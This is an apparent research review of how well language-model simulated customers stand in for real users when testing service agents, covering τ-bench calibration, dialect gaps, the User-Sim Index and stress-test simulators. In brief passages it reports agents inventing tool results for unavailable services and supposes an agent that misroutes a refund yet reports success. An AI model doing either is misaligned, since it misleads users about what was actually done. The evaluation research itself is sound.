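The effect of the sorting depends on how the underlying success rates are spread. If all rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected underlying rate of (k + 1)/7. This is 14% for the bottom level, which would account for nearly half of the 30.8-point gap, and 57% for the 60% level, which would account for only 3 of the 21 points. The agent solved 67.8% of the shop tasks on average with GPT-4o as the customer, so the tasks were easier than this assumption implies and the expected rate is higher at both levels. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks therefore looks real, while much of the underestimate on the hardest ones may come from the sorting.

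The researchers later told the simulated customer to use polite expressions sparingly and ran the 18 tasks five more times. Eleven tasks changed level, and the researchers took this as evidence that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. They may be right, but a task with an underlying success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four even with the same prompt.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Choosing three tasks from each level fixed the agent's average success with simulated customers at 50%, only about 5 points above the 45.2% with people in the United States. The average shop task is easier than the selected ones, and on the easiest tasks, tests with simulated customers consistently overestimated the agent's success with the younger participants. A test on the whole benchmark gives more weight to these easy tasks, so it would tend to show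 the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found.

For estimating success rates at each level of difficulty, some simulators were about as close to a group of people as another group of people would be. The calibration error between one group of people and another was 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched this figure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-4o came within 2 points of it. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error of 33.9 points.

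The choice of simulating model can substantially change an agent's measured success rate. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The study could not determine whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the public benchmark during training. In either case, a developer who upgraded the simulated customer between two tests could see the success rate rise by about 9 points even though the agent had not changed.

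### Differences between groups of users

A simulated customer produces a single success rate, but real users' results differed by group. *Lost in Simulation* compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and divided both groups by age. Its participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
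|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

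The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English, after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, they were about 3.5 times as high. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The cause of the gap between the American groups is less clear. The researchers selected participants by race and dialect together and relied on people's own descriptions of their everyday English, so the study can't separate the effects of race and dialect or show that the agent misread dialect. Average message length, politeness and number of questions were nearly the same in both groups. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong version of a product, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2%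 with speakers of Standard American English.

The calibration errors of the smaller groups should also be read with caution, because calibration error adds up absolute differences and chance variation therefore always raises it. A group of 40 people who each complete four tasks provides about 27 conversations per difficulty level. Even if the true success rates with people and with the simulator were identical and near 50%, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 8 points. The difference between the two dialect groups rests on far more conversations than the differences between age groups. Because of this difference, a developer who relied on the simulated average of 50% would have been almost exactly right about one dialect group's average and more than 10 points too optimistic about the other's.

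### What the customer thinks of the result

All these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. In the 495 conversations compared, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of those that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They therefore reported success at least as often when a conversation failed the check as when it passed.

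One reason is that a correct refusal passes the check. If the airline's policy forbids a change and the agent declines to make it, the database matches the target even though the customer didn't get what they wanted. Of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by policy, 81% passed the check.

The participants may still be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. A customer cannot see the database, so if an agent sends a refund to the wrong card and reports that everything is done, the customer may be satisfied. The check catches this kind of error, while the survey records whether participants thought the agent explained itself well or asked too many questions. Zhou and colleagues found almost no relation between the check's results and people's ratings of the conversation, including how efficient the agent was and whether they would use it again.

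Ratings from a language model did not fill this gap. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more favourably than the participants had. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its average was 1.11 points higher, more than half of the scale's range. It also gave higher ratings for whether the customer would use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the task was complete. The participants' interface may have contributed to the difference, because it displayed some of the agent's intermediate steps, and some people complained that this made the replies look long-winded.

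### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine all these comparisons in the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores are for the behavioural dimensions, one is for calibration and one is for ratings. The calibration score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The ratings score uses the same formula, but the error is the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey answers. Both errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

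| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
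| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, almost 17 points below people. The largest gap was in style, where even the best simulator, Qwen3-235B, scored 60.8. More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4 had an index of 59.2, below the 61.8 of the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The ranking also seems to hold for more than one agent. When the researchers repeated the test with five simulators and an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order stayed largely the same, although the people they compared the simulators with had talked to the GPT-5.2 agent.

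The index weights its components equally, which wouldn't suit every study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks near the bottom because it writes unlike a customer, yet the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human rates as those with any other simulator. Someone who only wants to estimate success rates could reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1. The style score also includes how often a customer uses dashes, which probably makes little difference to an agent looking up an order.

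### People who play a part

The people compared with simulators in both studies were playing characters rather than acting as real customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, one character has won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything. Another wants the most expensive of several skateboards, believing that a higher price means better quality, but the participants playing this character would not receive the skateboard. Participants had instructions to complete every request and not to make up information.

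Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 review the human conversations and keep only those where the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. One of the researchers independently judged 51 conversations and considered 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. Filtering out careless work is sensible, but it can also remove some of the ways people depart from a script.

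In both studies, people brought their own wording, patience and mistakes, but the customer's goal U was fixed from the start, as it is for a scripted human. This is a fair way to test whether a model speaks and reacts like a person with the same goal, but it means that neither study observed anyone forming a preference of their own.

It is hard to predict how the results would change with real customers. A customer who changes their mind halfway through would make the agent's job harder than any participant did. But real customers also know their own situation, whereas participants had to remember somebody else's. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the failures with people may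 have happened because participants were playing a role. A participant who forgets the second item on a list fails the task, while a real customer would be more likely to remember it, or to decide that it didn't matter.

### Where simulation predicted the human result

Other studies have used participants with goals or experiences of their own, and some of the results are much better for simulation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In about half, people got help with a maths problem they had picked from a collection. In the rest, they wrote a document on a topic from a list or one of their own, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

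The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in similar conversations and rate the assistants. They sorted the ratings into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document, and compared the order of the groups with the order in people's ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. With a basic prompt for the simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt also included a profile of the user, with details such as message length and how the person gives feedback. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with 5 to 7 dollars for a human one.

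These correlations are useful at that price, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator had to match. To build each profile, GPT-4o read what a person had written and extracted their habits, what they understood of the problem or what they wanted in the document. The result shows that a simulator can approximate people whose conversations are already on record, but not how well it would do with new users. In the writing task, as with the intent summaries of Naous and colleagues, the profile may also include preferences that the person formed only during the conversation.

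Individual users are harder to predict than averages. When two people worked with the same assistant on the same writing topic, their ratings differed in 78.5% of pairs, and by more than one point in 41.9%. In tutoring, only one of the two reached the right answer in 35.3% of pairs. Dou and colleagues treat this variation as a reason to model users individually. It is also why they compare groups of conversations.

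An even closer match comes from a study of chatbots that conduct research interviews. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five of these chatbots interview 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or the use of AI at work. The participants talked about their own lives instead of playing a part. The researchers also built 30 simulated participants for each topic. Each had a short biography, a low, medium or high value for traits such as memory and openness, and 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asked a question, the program retrieved the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model wrote the answer.

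Five interviewers and three topics gave 15 pairs of human and simulated studies. The correlation between human and simulated results was at least 0.74 on 10 of 12 measures. The table shows seven of the 12.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's supportive remarks | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Interviewer's leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Share of planned topics covered | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
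| Length of participants' answers | 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| Amount of relevant material in the answers | 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Participants' overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| Participants' comfort | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.85 |

The correlations are highest for things the interviewer largely controls. An interviewer that thanks people after every answer will thank simulated participants too. The correlations are lower for how much participants reveal, and lowest for how they feel about the interview. The interviewer's control would also explain why the quality of the simulator mattered so little. When Ivey and colleagues replaced their main simulating model with a small one of 4 billion parameters, the average correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

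The transcripts show one reason why comfort is hard to predict. Real and simulated participants both complained when an interviewer kept repeating a question. But real participants who disliked a sensitive question often reported it only afterwards, whereas simulated participants tended to refuse openly, which prompted the interviewer to change the subject. Here the simulated participants were more outspoken than people, the opposite of what the τ-bench studies found. A developer who saw only the simulated interviews might wrongly conclude that the interviewer moves on when a question makes someone uncomfortable.

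High correlations are also compatible with the inflated ratings on τ-bench. If a simulator rated every assistant exactly two points higher than people did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. Ivey and colleagues' simulation erred in the other direction, underestimating both comfort and overall experience. A simulator may therefore be good enough to choose the better of two agents but still misjudge how satisfied people will be with either.

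Choosing between agents is easier when they differ a lot. In the writing task of Dou and colleagues, people rated most of the assistants similarly, and only the two Phi-3 models stood out. When the researchers later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in writing, while Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. The simulated user could clearly identify a poor assistant, but differences of a few hundredths of a point among the others are weak grounds for preferring one.

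Some roles are also easier to simulate than others. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests agents that must find information scattered across an organization of up to 20 people. Each simulated colleague has a fixed set of documents and answers questions about them. Some don't have the information but know who does. A language model can play this role far more easily than that of an indecisive customer, because it only has to read documents accurately and doesn't need preferences about flights or skateboards. To behave like real colleagues, though, it would also have to sometimes take two days to reply or misremember what a document says.

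Finally, both successful comparisons relied on data from the people they were predicting. Dou and colleagues took their profiles from the recorded conversations, and Ivey and colleagues set the proportions of talkative and reserved simulated participants after surveying the human participants. That adjustment was modest, and Ivey and colleagues settled the rest of the design before they saw the human results. But a developer who doesn't yet know their users would have to guess those proportions or recruit some of the users first.

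## Why are simulated users so agreeable, and can that be corrected?

On τ-bench, simulated customers were more polite than people, gave details sooner and cooperated when the agent made mistakes. Researchers have linked this to how companies train language models, to the prompt, and to how rationally the models predict people will act.

Agreeableness covers several traits, and a correction may change one without affecting the rest. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines traits including sycophancy, politeness, patience, explicitness and consistency. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. The simulators failed to show a decline in willingness to buy in the particular customers who lost interest. Making every simulated customer a little ruder would not fix this, and the paper argues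 that general niceness is not the main fault.

### Assistants in the user's role

Companies train chatbots to give complete, orderly answers and to help whoever is talking to them. Prompting a chatbot to play a customer does not undo that training.

Naous and colleagues tested how easily a model playing a user slips back into the assistant's role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 cases. In the rest, it tried to answer its own question. UserLM-8B, which they had trained on real users' messages, stayed in role in 94%. In another test, the user asked who sang a song, and the assistant suggested exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o kept to its question in 71% of cases and UserLM-8B in 95%.

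Neither test has a human result for comparison. A person might guess the answer or decide that unusual instruments sound interesting. A high score therefore shows that a simulator stays in its assigned role, which a real user might not do.

Naous and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how well it ended conversations where real users had ended them, counting both missed and premature endings as errors. GPT-4o scored 1.4 and UserLM-8B scored 63.5. A simulated user that hardly ever leaves gives the agent extra chances to recover from its mistakes.

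Better assistants did not make better simulated users. The smaller GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o in both role tests, scoring 80% and 89%. But GPT-4o did better on some other measures, such as varying the wording of its opening request, so the results don't fully support Naous and colleagues' claim that better assistants make worse simulators.

They also trained user models from both base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no assistant training, and assistant versions of the same models. The user models that started from base models predicted real users' messages better, which is fairly direct evidence that assistant training makes a model harder to turn into a simulated user. But before any training on user messages, the assistant versions had predicted those messages better than the base models did, so assistant training had evidently not removed the ability to predict how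 users write.

### The whole task in the prompt

A simulated customer on τ-bench receives its full instruction before it writes anything, and writing a long message takes it no effort. In maths and coding conversations, GPT-4o playing the user repeated a required detail 9% of the time and left out an unnecessary one 15% of the time. UserLM-8B did these 54% and 38% of the time.

A complete brief makes front-loading possible, but the prompt cannot be the whole cause. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues had the same instruction in a panel beside the chat, and they still gave fewer details at the start than the simulated customer did, perhaps because typing takes effort.

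### Expecting people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had already made. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose as if it were a participant, the correlation was 0.90.

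Step-by-step reasoning also removed variety. On a sample of 1,000 choices, repeated answers to the same question were identical, so asking the model 15 times would not simulate 15 different participants. Without reasoning, the answers were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

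Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn from books and articles whose editors have removed the mistakes. They also found that people, like models, expect others to act more rationally than they really do. As a result, when GPT-4o inferred someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A simulated user that is too rational may therefore look convincing to a human judge.

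Later findings are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated many experiments from psychology and economics and found that larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally on tasks about beliefs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models satisfy the axioms of rational choice more often than other models. But a review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), cites evidence that models are easier to nudge than people are, which suggests that they are not consistently rational.

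Models may sometimes seem more rational than people only because they react less to events. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a forecasting task that measures how strongly a forecaster reacts to the latest change. The rational score is 0 in a stable environment and 0.94 in an unstable one, while people scored 0.59 and 0.89. Every model reacted less than people in both environments, which brought the models closer to the rational score in the stable environment but took them further from it in the unstable one.

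These experiments measure choices and forecasts in settings where there is no agent to please. They might explain why a simulated traveller is consistent and decisive, but they do little to explain why it thanks the agent so often.

### Training on what users write

If assistant training is a cause, an obvious correction is to train the simulator on real users. A program that detects AI-written text gave messages from UserLM-8B, a simulator trained this way, an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o had been instructed to spread details over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos.

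But UserLM-8B is harder to control. It added demands that were not in the task more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% compared with 1.1%), such as forbidding the assistant to use built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users also add demands, but this can make the task harder. GPT-4o's lower success as an assistant when talking to UserLM-8B may therefore come partly from the extra demands rather than from a more realistic manner. On τ-bench, UserLM-8B resembled people less than GPT-4o did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

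Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, tried to combine real data with control over how the simulated person behaves. They trained a simulator of people seeking emotional support on 8,868 Reddit conversations and gave it nine settings, including how much the person resists advice and how much they disclose. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely its behaviour matched the settings. On psychological settings such as resistance and disclosure, models that were only prompted scored around 0.2, and the new simulator scored above 0.4.

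The resistance setting has three levels. If each were equally common, a simulator that always showed the same level would score about 0.17. The prompted models therefore did little better than a simulator that ignored the setting. Training on real conversations helped, but even the new simulator often showed a different level from the one requested.

### Asking for less politeness

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than training a new model. When *Lost in Simulation* used a prompt to limit the simulated customer to one or two polite expressions per conversation, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. Calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants in India and Kenya, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria.

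Zhou and colleagues tried a broader persona prompt, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 25 airline and 25 shop tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
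| Words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that switch to another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Error-reaction score | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give details, as intended. But it made the customer about twice as uncertain as people were, and instructions to show frustration did not produce more emotion.

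The fall in the index is less decisive than it looks. The error-reaction score, which rests on unreliable phrase counts, accounts for 3.9 of the 6.3 points lost. For example, the share of emotional turns changed by only about one turn in 170, but this lowered the score for that measure from 100 to 70. Calibration error is also unstable on so few tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's error was 0.10 on all 165 tasks and 0.18 on these 50. Zhou and colleagues say that the trial does not rule out a better prompt. The trial does show that a prompt written to correct known faults can introduce new ones.

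### Difficult users by design

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, did not rely on a prompt alone. They started with a cooperative simulated user and added programs that trigger four kinds of difficult behaviour:

- **Unavailable services:** a language model adds three wishes that the agent's tools cannot meet, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
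- **Digressions:** the user mixes in remarks about personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** the user may become angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the details but has not finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user stays cynical.
- **Incomplete messages:** the user sends fragments such as "Book train, 2" or breaks off in mid-sentence.

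Another program tracks which details the user has given and keeps the user from leaving until the agent has them all. The researchers discarded and reran any conversation that lacked a necessary detail.

They tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking trains, taxis, restaurants and hotels. The table shows three agents' success rates on τ-bench. The last column shows the average relative fall across all five agents and both sets of tasks.

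| Simulated user | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% | 21.8% | – |
| Unavailable services | 41.7% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 12% |
| Digressions | 39.5% | 32.3% | 14.7% | 29% |
| Impatience | 45.1% | 37.6% | 17.8% | 11% |
| Incomplete messages | 45.4% | 39.3% | 16.4% | 18% |

Some losses were much larger. On MultiWOZ, incomplete messages cut the success rate of Qwen3-30B from 48.3% to 26.1%. GPT-4.1-mini coped well with most single behaviours but did worse when the researchers combined two.

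The conversations show how the agents failed. All five apologized much more to impatient users, which used up some of the 30 steps the test allowed and could provoke more anger. Chatting about a customer's holiday also leaves an agent fewer steps for the booking. When users asked for unavailable services, Qwen3-235B more often invented results instead of getting them from its tools.

Describing the same behaviours in a prompt had less effect. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 87.6% of tasks when the simulator was prompted to both digress and send incomplete messages, but in 76.1% with the added programs. Nine human judges preferred the new simulator to the prompted one in about 70% of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with real customers. The findings of Liu and colleagues are another reason for caution, since people can also be wrong about how others behave.

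### Borrowing real users' habits

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate instructions about behaviour. When told that the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's original behavioural instructions and 514 without them. Removing these instructions raised the agent's average success on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. The benchmark's difficulty can therefore depend on how the model playing the customer acts out a line such as "you are upset".

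To replace such instructions, Zhu and colleagues built 7,275 profiles from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, such as to use "hmm" when hesitating. The commands usually come with examples from the person's own messages, which show the simulator how strongly to apply them.

They then simulated 600 of the conversations with and without profiles, and GPT-4o judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five aspects of their behaviour. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. One of the five aspects, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time in both conditions. On the other four, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%, so most comparisons still failed even with profiles.

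The profiles also had an advantage they would not have with a new user. Zhu and colleagues removed examples from the conversation under test but kept commands from it. The whole profile came from other conversations in only 70 of the 600 cases.

Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned these profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench. The agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks, compared with customers who had no behavioural instructions. The change for individual simulators ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they did not measure the agent's success with real customers, so it isn't clear that the lower rates are more accurate.

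Some of the failures came from the simulated customer. In one airline task, the customer should have asked to cancel two named bookings, but a terse profile led it to ask the agent only to cancel the bookings "as listed". The agent cancelled four. A good agent would have checked, but a real customer who wanted to keep the other two would probably have named the ones to cancel.

### Resistance that follows a script

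A simulator told to be difficult changes its manner but is still following instructions. The impatient customer designed by Shim and colleagues may insult the agent, but it supplies every detail, stays until the end and keeps its original goal U throughout.

If the trip-booking script has the simulated traveller reject the first flight and accept the second, the agent learns nothing about the first flight from the refusal, because the traveller would have rejected any flight offered first. A real traveller's refusal is evidence that the flight doesn't suit her, even if she can't say why. The scripted traveller refuses only because it is complying with the experimenter, so its refusal is as uninformative about the flight as approval from a traveller told to approve everything.

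One τ-bench task requires the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. When Zhu and colleagues gave the simulated customer a hesitant person's profile, it agreed to cancel at the first attempt and the run failed. Some real customers would also have given in, but only the scripted persistence counts as correct.

Impatience that depends on how the agent behaves is more informative than a fixed refusal, because a faster agent will provoke less of it. The experimenter still decides what counts as a delay and how the customer responds.

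### What a stress test can establish

Scripted difficulty is useful because the experimenter controls it. In the tests by Shim and colleagues, the customer's original goal stayed the same and the agent eventually received every necessary detail. If success falls when the customer digresses, the cause must be how the agent handles digressions within the step limit. If an agent invents a tool's result when a simulated customer asks for an unavailable service, the developer has found a real fault and can fix it without knowing how often customers make such requests.

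Such tests can also reveal gaps in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants with simulated users generally have language models play the users. When Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on conversations with cooperative users, it succeeded in 91.6% of tasks with cooperative users but in 61.2% when users asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised its success rate on those requests to 85.7% without lowering it for cooperative users. The training and test users came from the same kind of simulator, so the model may have partly learned to handle that simulator's habits.

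Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one, since real customers can be difficult in ways the experimenter didn't include. A developer also can't predict an agent's overall success from the results without knowing how common each behaviour is. GPT-4.1-mini's expected success rate on τ-bench is 44.9% if one customer in ten digresses and the rest cooperate, but 41.9% if six in ten digress. Neither figure accounts for customers who lose patience and leave, because simulated customers cannot leave until the agent has everything it needs.

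## Can a simulated person form, change or contradict a preference?

Even a difficult simulated customer usually keeps the goal it was given. But in 2026, several research groups built simulated users whose preferences develop during the conversation or from one task to the next.

### Opening up one feature at a time

CoPref, a model by Saracay and colleagues, represents a shopper who doesn't yet know everything she will care about. The shopper has a hidden target item, and her preferred value for each product feature, such as price, neckline or fabric, is the value that item has. Her preference state at turn t is the set of features on which she has already formed a preference. She can state preferences only on those features, and at the end she judges the agent's recommendations by them alone.

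For most simulated users, Sₜ contains every feature from the first turn, so an agent does best by asking about everything at once. A CoPref shopper cannot answer many of those questions, because a feature enters Sₜ only when the agent handles it in a way that suits the feature's type. The three feature types come from information economics.

| Type of feature | What brings it into Sₜ | Example |
|---|---|---|
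| Search | a question, an example or an explanation | size |
| Experience | an example that mentions the feature | a neckline she can judge only when she sees it |
| Credence | an explanation | viscose or lyocell fabric |

The update rule is therefore

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features that the agent's latest message opens}

and Sₜ can grow but never shrink.

The same feature can be of different types for different people. In the sweater study, 11 of the 25 participants asked for both examples and explanations, and 14 asked for only one kind of help. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone. These results support the idea that people need different kinds of help, and the help usually led participants to state a preference. But participants always received the help they asked for, so the study didn't test whether an explanation would have worked as well as an example. It also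 didn't check whether anyone still held the same preference later.

### CoShop

Saracay and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothing, films and books. Each shopper represents a real person from purchase or rating records, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A language model writes the shopper's messages and receives only the features in Sₜ, so it cannot reveal the others.

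The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and team accuracy is the share of conversations in which she picks the target. An agent can therefore fail because it doesn't find the target, or because the shopper hasn't learned enough to recognize the target when the agent recommends it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a team accuracy of 94.3% when it received every preference at the start, and 27.6% with CoPref shoppers. In an intermediate test, where the shopper started with few preferences but could answer any question, accuracy averaged 51.3%. About 43 of the 67 points lost therefore came from having to learn the preferences in a short conversation, and about 24 from features for which a question could not bring out the shopper's preference. On films, two of the five models did no worse with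 CoPref shoppers than with shoppers who could answer any question.

The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, and their descriptions of examples often repeated what the shopper had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Fuller descriptions would probably help real shoppers too, since they can't react to a feature that nobody has mentioned.

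CoShop's method of assigning the types is less convincing because it relies on statistics from past purchases. If a customer chose black clothes much more often than their share of the catalogue would predict, CoShop treats colour as a search feature for her. If she chose them about as often as their share, colour is an experience feature. If black is rare in the catalogue, or she tended to avoid it, colour is a credence feature.

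Under this rule, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, presumably because any single author is rare among 39,050 books. None of them can name an author they like until the agent has explained something about authors. Similarly, no clothing shopper can say whether she needs a waterproof garment until she has seen an example. Real customers could answer both questions immediately, so some of the 24-point loss may come from the rule.

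### A dress in ten turns

In one sample conversation, the agent was GPT-5.2 and the researchers allowed ten turns instead of five. The target was a black cotton A-line dress with a frill-trimmed collar, puff sleeves and a gathered waist, for under 40 dollars.

1. The simulated shopper starts with four known features: a dress, A-line, no hood and no pockets. She asks for something simple and "nothing too fussy".
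2. The agent asks eight questions without looking at the catalogue. Three features open, and she says she wants a casual dress in solid black. She can't name a budget, because price is an experience feature for her and she hasn't seen any dresses. Neckline is a search feature, so she should be able to answer, but the program that interprets the agent's questions misses it. She replies that she is open to any neckline. She also asks for an explanation of the fabrics.
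3. The agent explains the fabrics, and cotton enters her preference state. It then asks whether "no pockets" really means none.
4. Five more turns go on questions. The agent returns to pockets and budget several times, and asks whether it should rule out ruffles.
5. After using up its 20 questions, the agent searches the catalogue and shows six plain black dresses costing between 10.15 and 22.02 dollars. Six more features open, including a collared neckline, a gathered waist and a budget of 40 dollars. She finds fault with all six dresses.
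6. The agent searches for a collared dress with a gathered waist and shows three. One is the target, at 33.88 dollars. Frill trim enters her preference state, and she says the dress looks cute.

The simulated shopper wanted a collar after seeing the six dresses in step 5, none of which had one. The agent's descriptions mentioned necklines, which let her form a preference about them, and the value "collared" came from the hidden target. Her budget appeared in the same way. The agent's messages determine when she forms a preference, but not what it is. A real shopper who looked at six round-necked dresses might have decided she liked round necks.

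The conversation also contains two apparent changes of mind that the model does not represent. The shopper asked for "nothing too fussy" although her target had frills and puff sleeves. The language model that wrote the phrase had been given only four plain features, and an agent that excluded ruffles because of it would have ruled out the only correct answer. Later, she rejected one dress partly for being stretchy and then asked whether the target had any stretch, "which I'd like". People do say such things, but here they are accidents of wording, and the hidden target stays the same.

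Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same shopper worse. It never showed her a dress, and its closing summary listed her budget as "no strong preference", although she had said she wasn't sure yet. The agent mistook an unformed preference for indifference, which would also be a mistake with a real customer.

### Wishes that give way, and wishes that appear late

People can also give up a preference when what they want isn't available. *ACCORD* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark with 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. Each scenario mixes four kinds of preference, and a language model playing the user follows a separate rule for each kind.

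| Kind | What the simulated user does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | states it only when the agent asks directly | no credit if unmet |
| Soft | admits to being flexible only when the agent has trouble meeting it | partial credit if unmet |
| Unachievable | accepts a fallback once the agent reports that the first wish is unavailable | full credit for the fallback |
| Triggered | states it only after the agent mentions the specific value | full credit if met |

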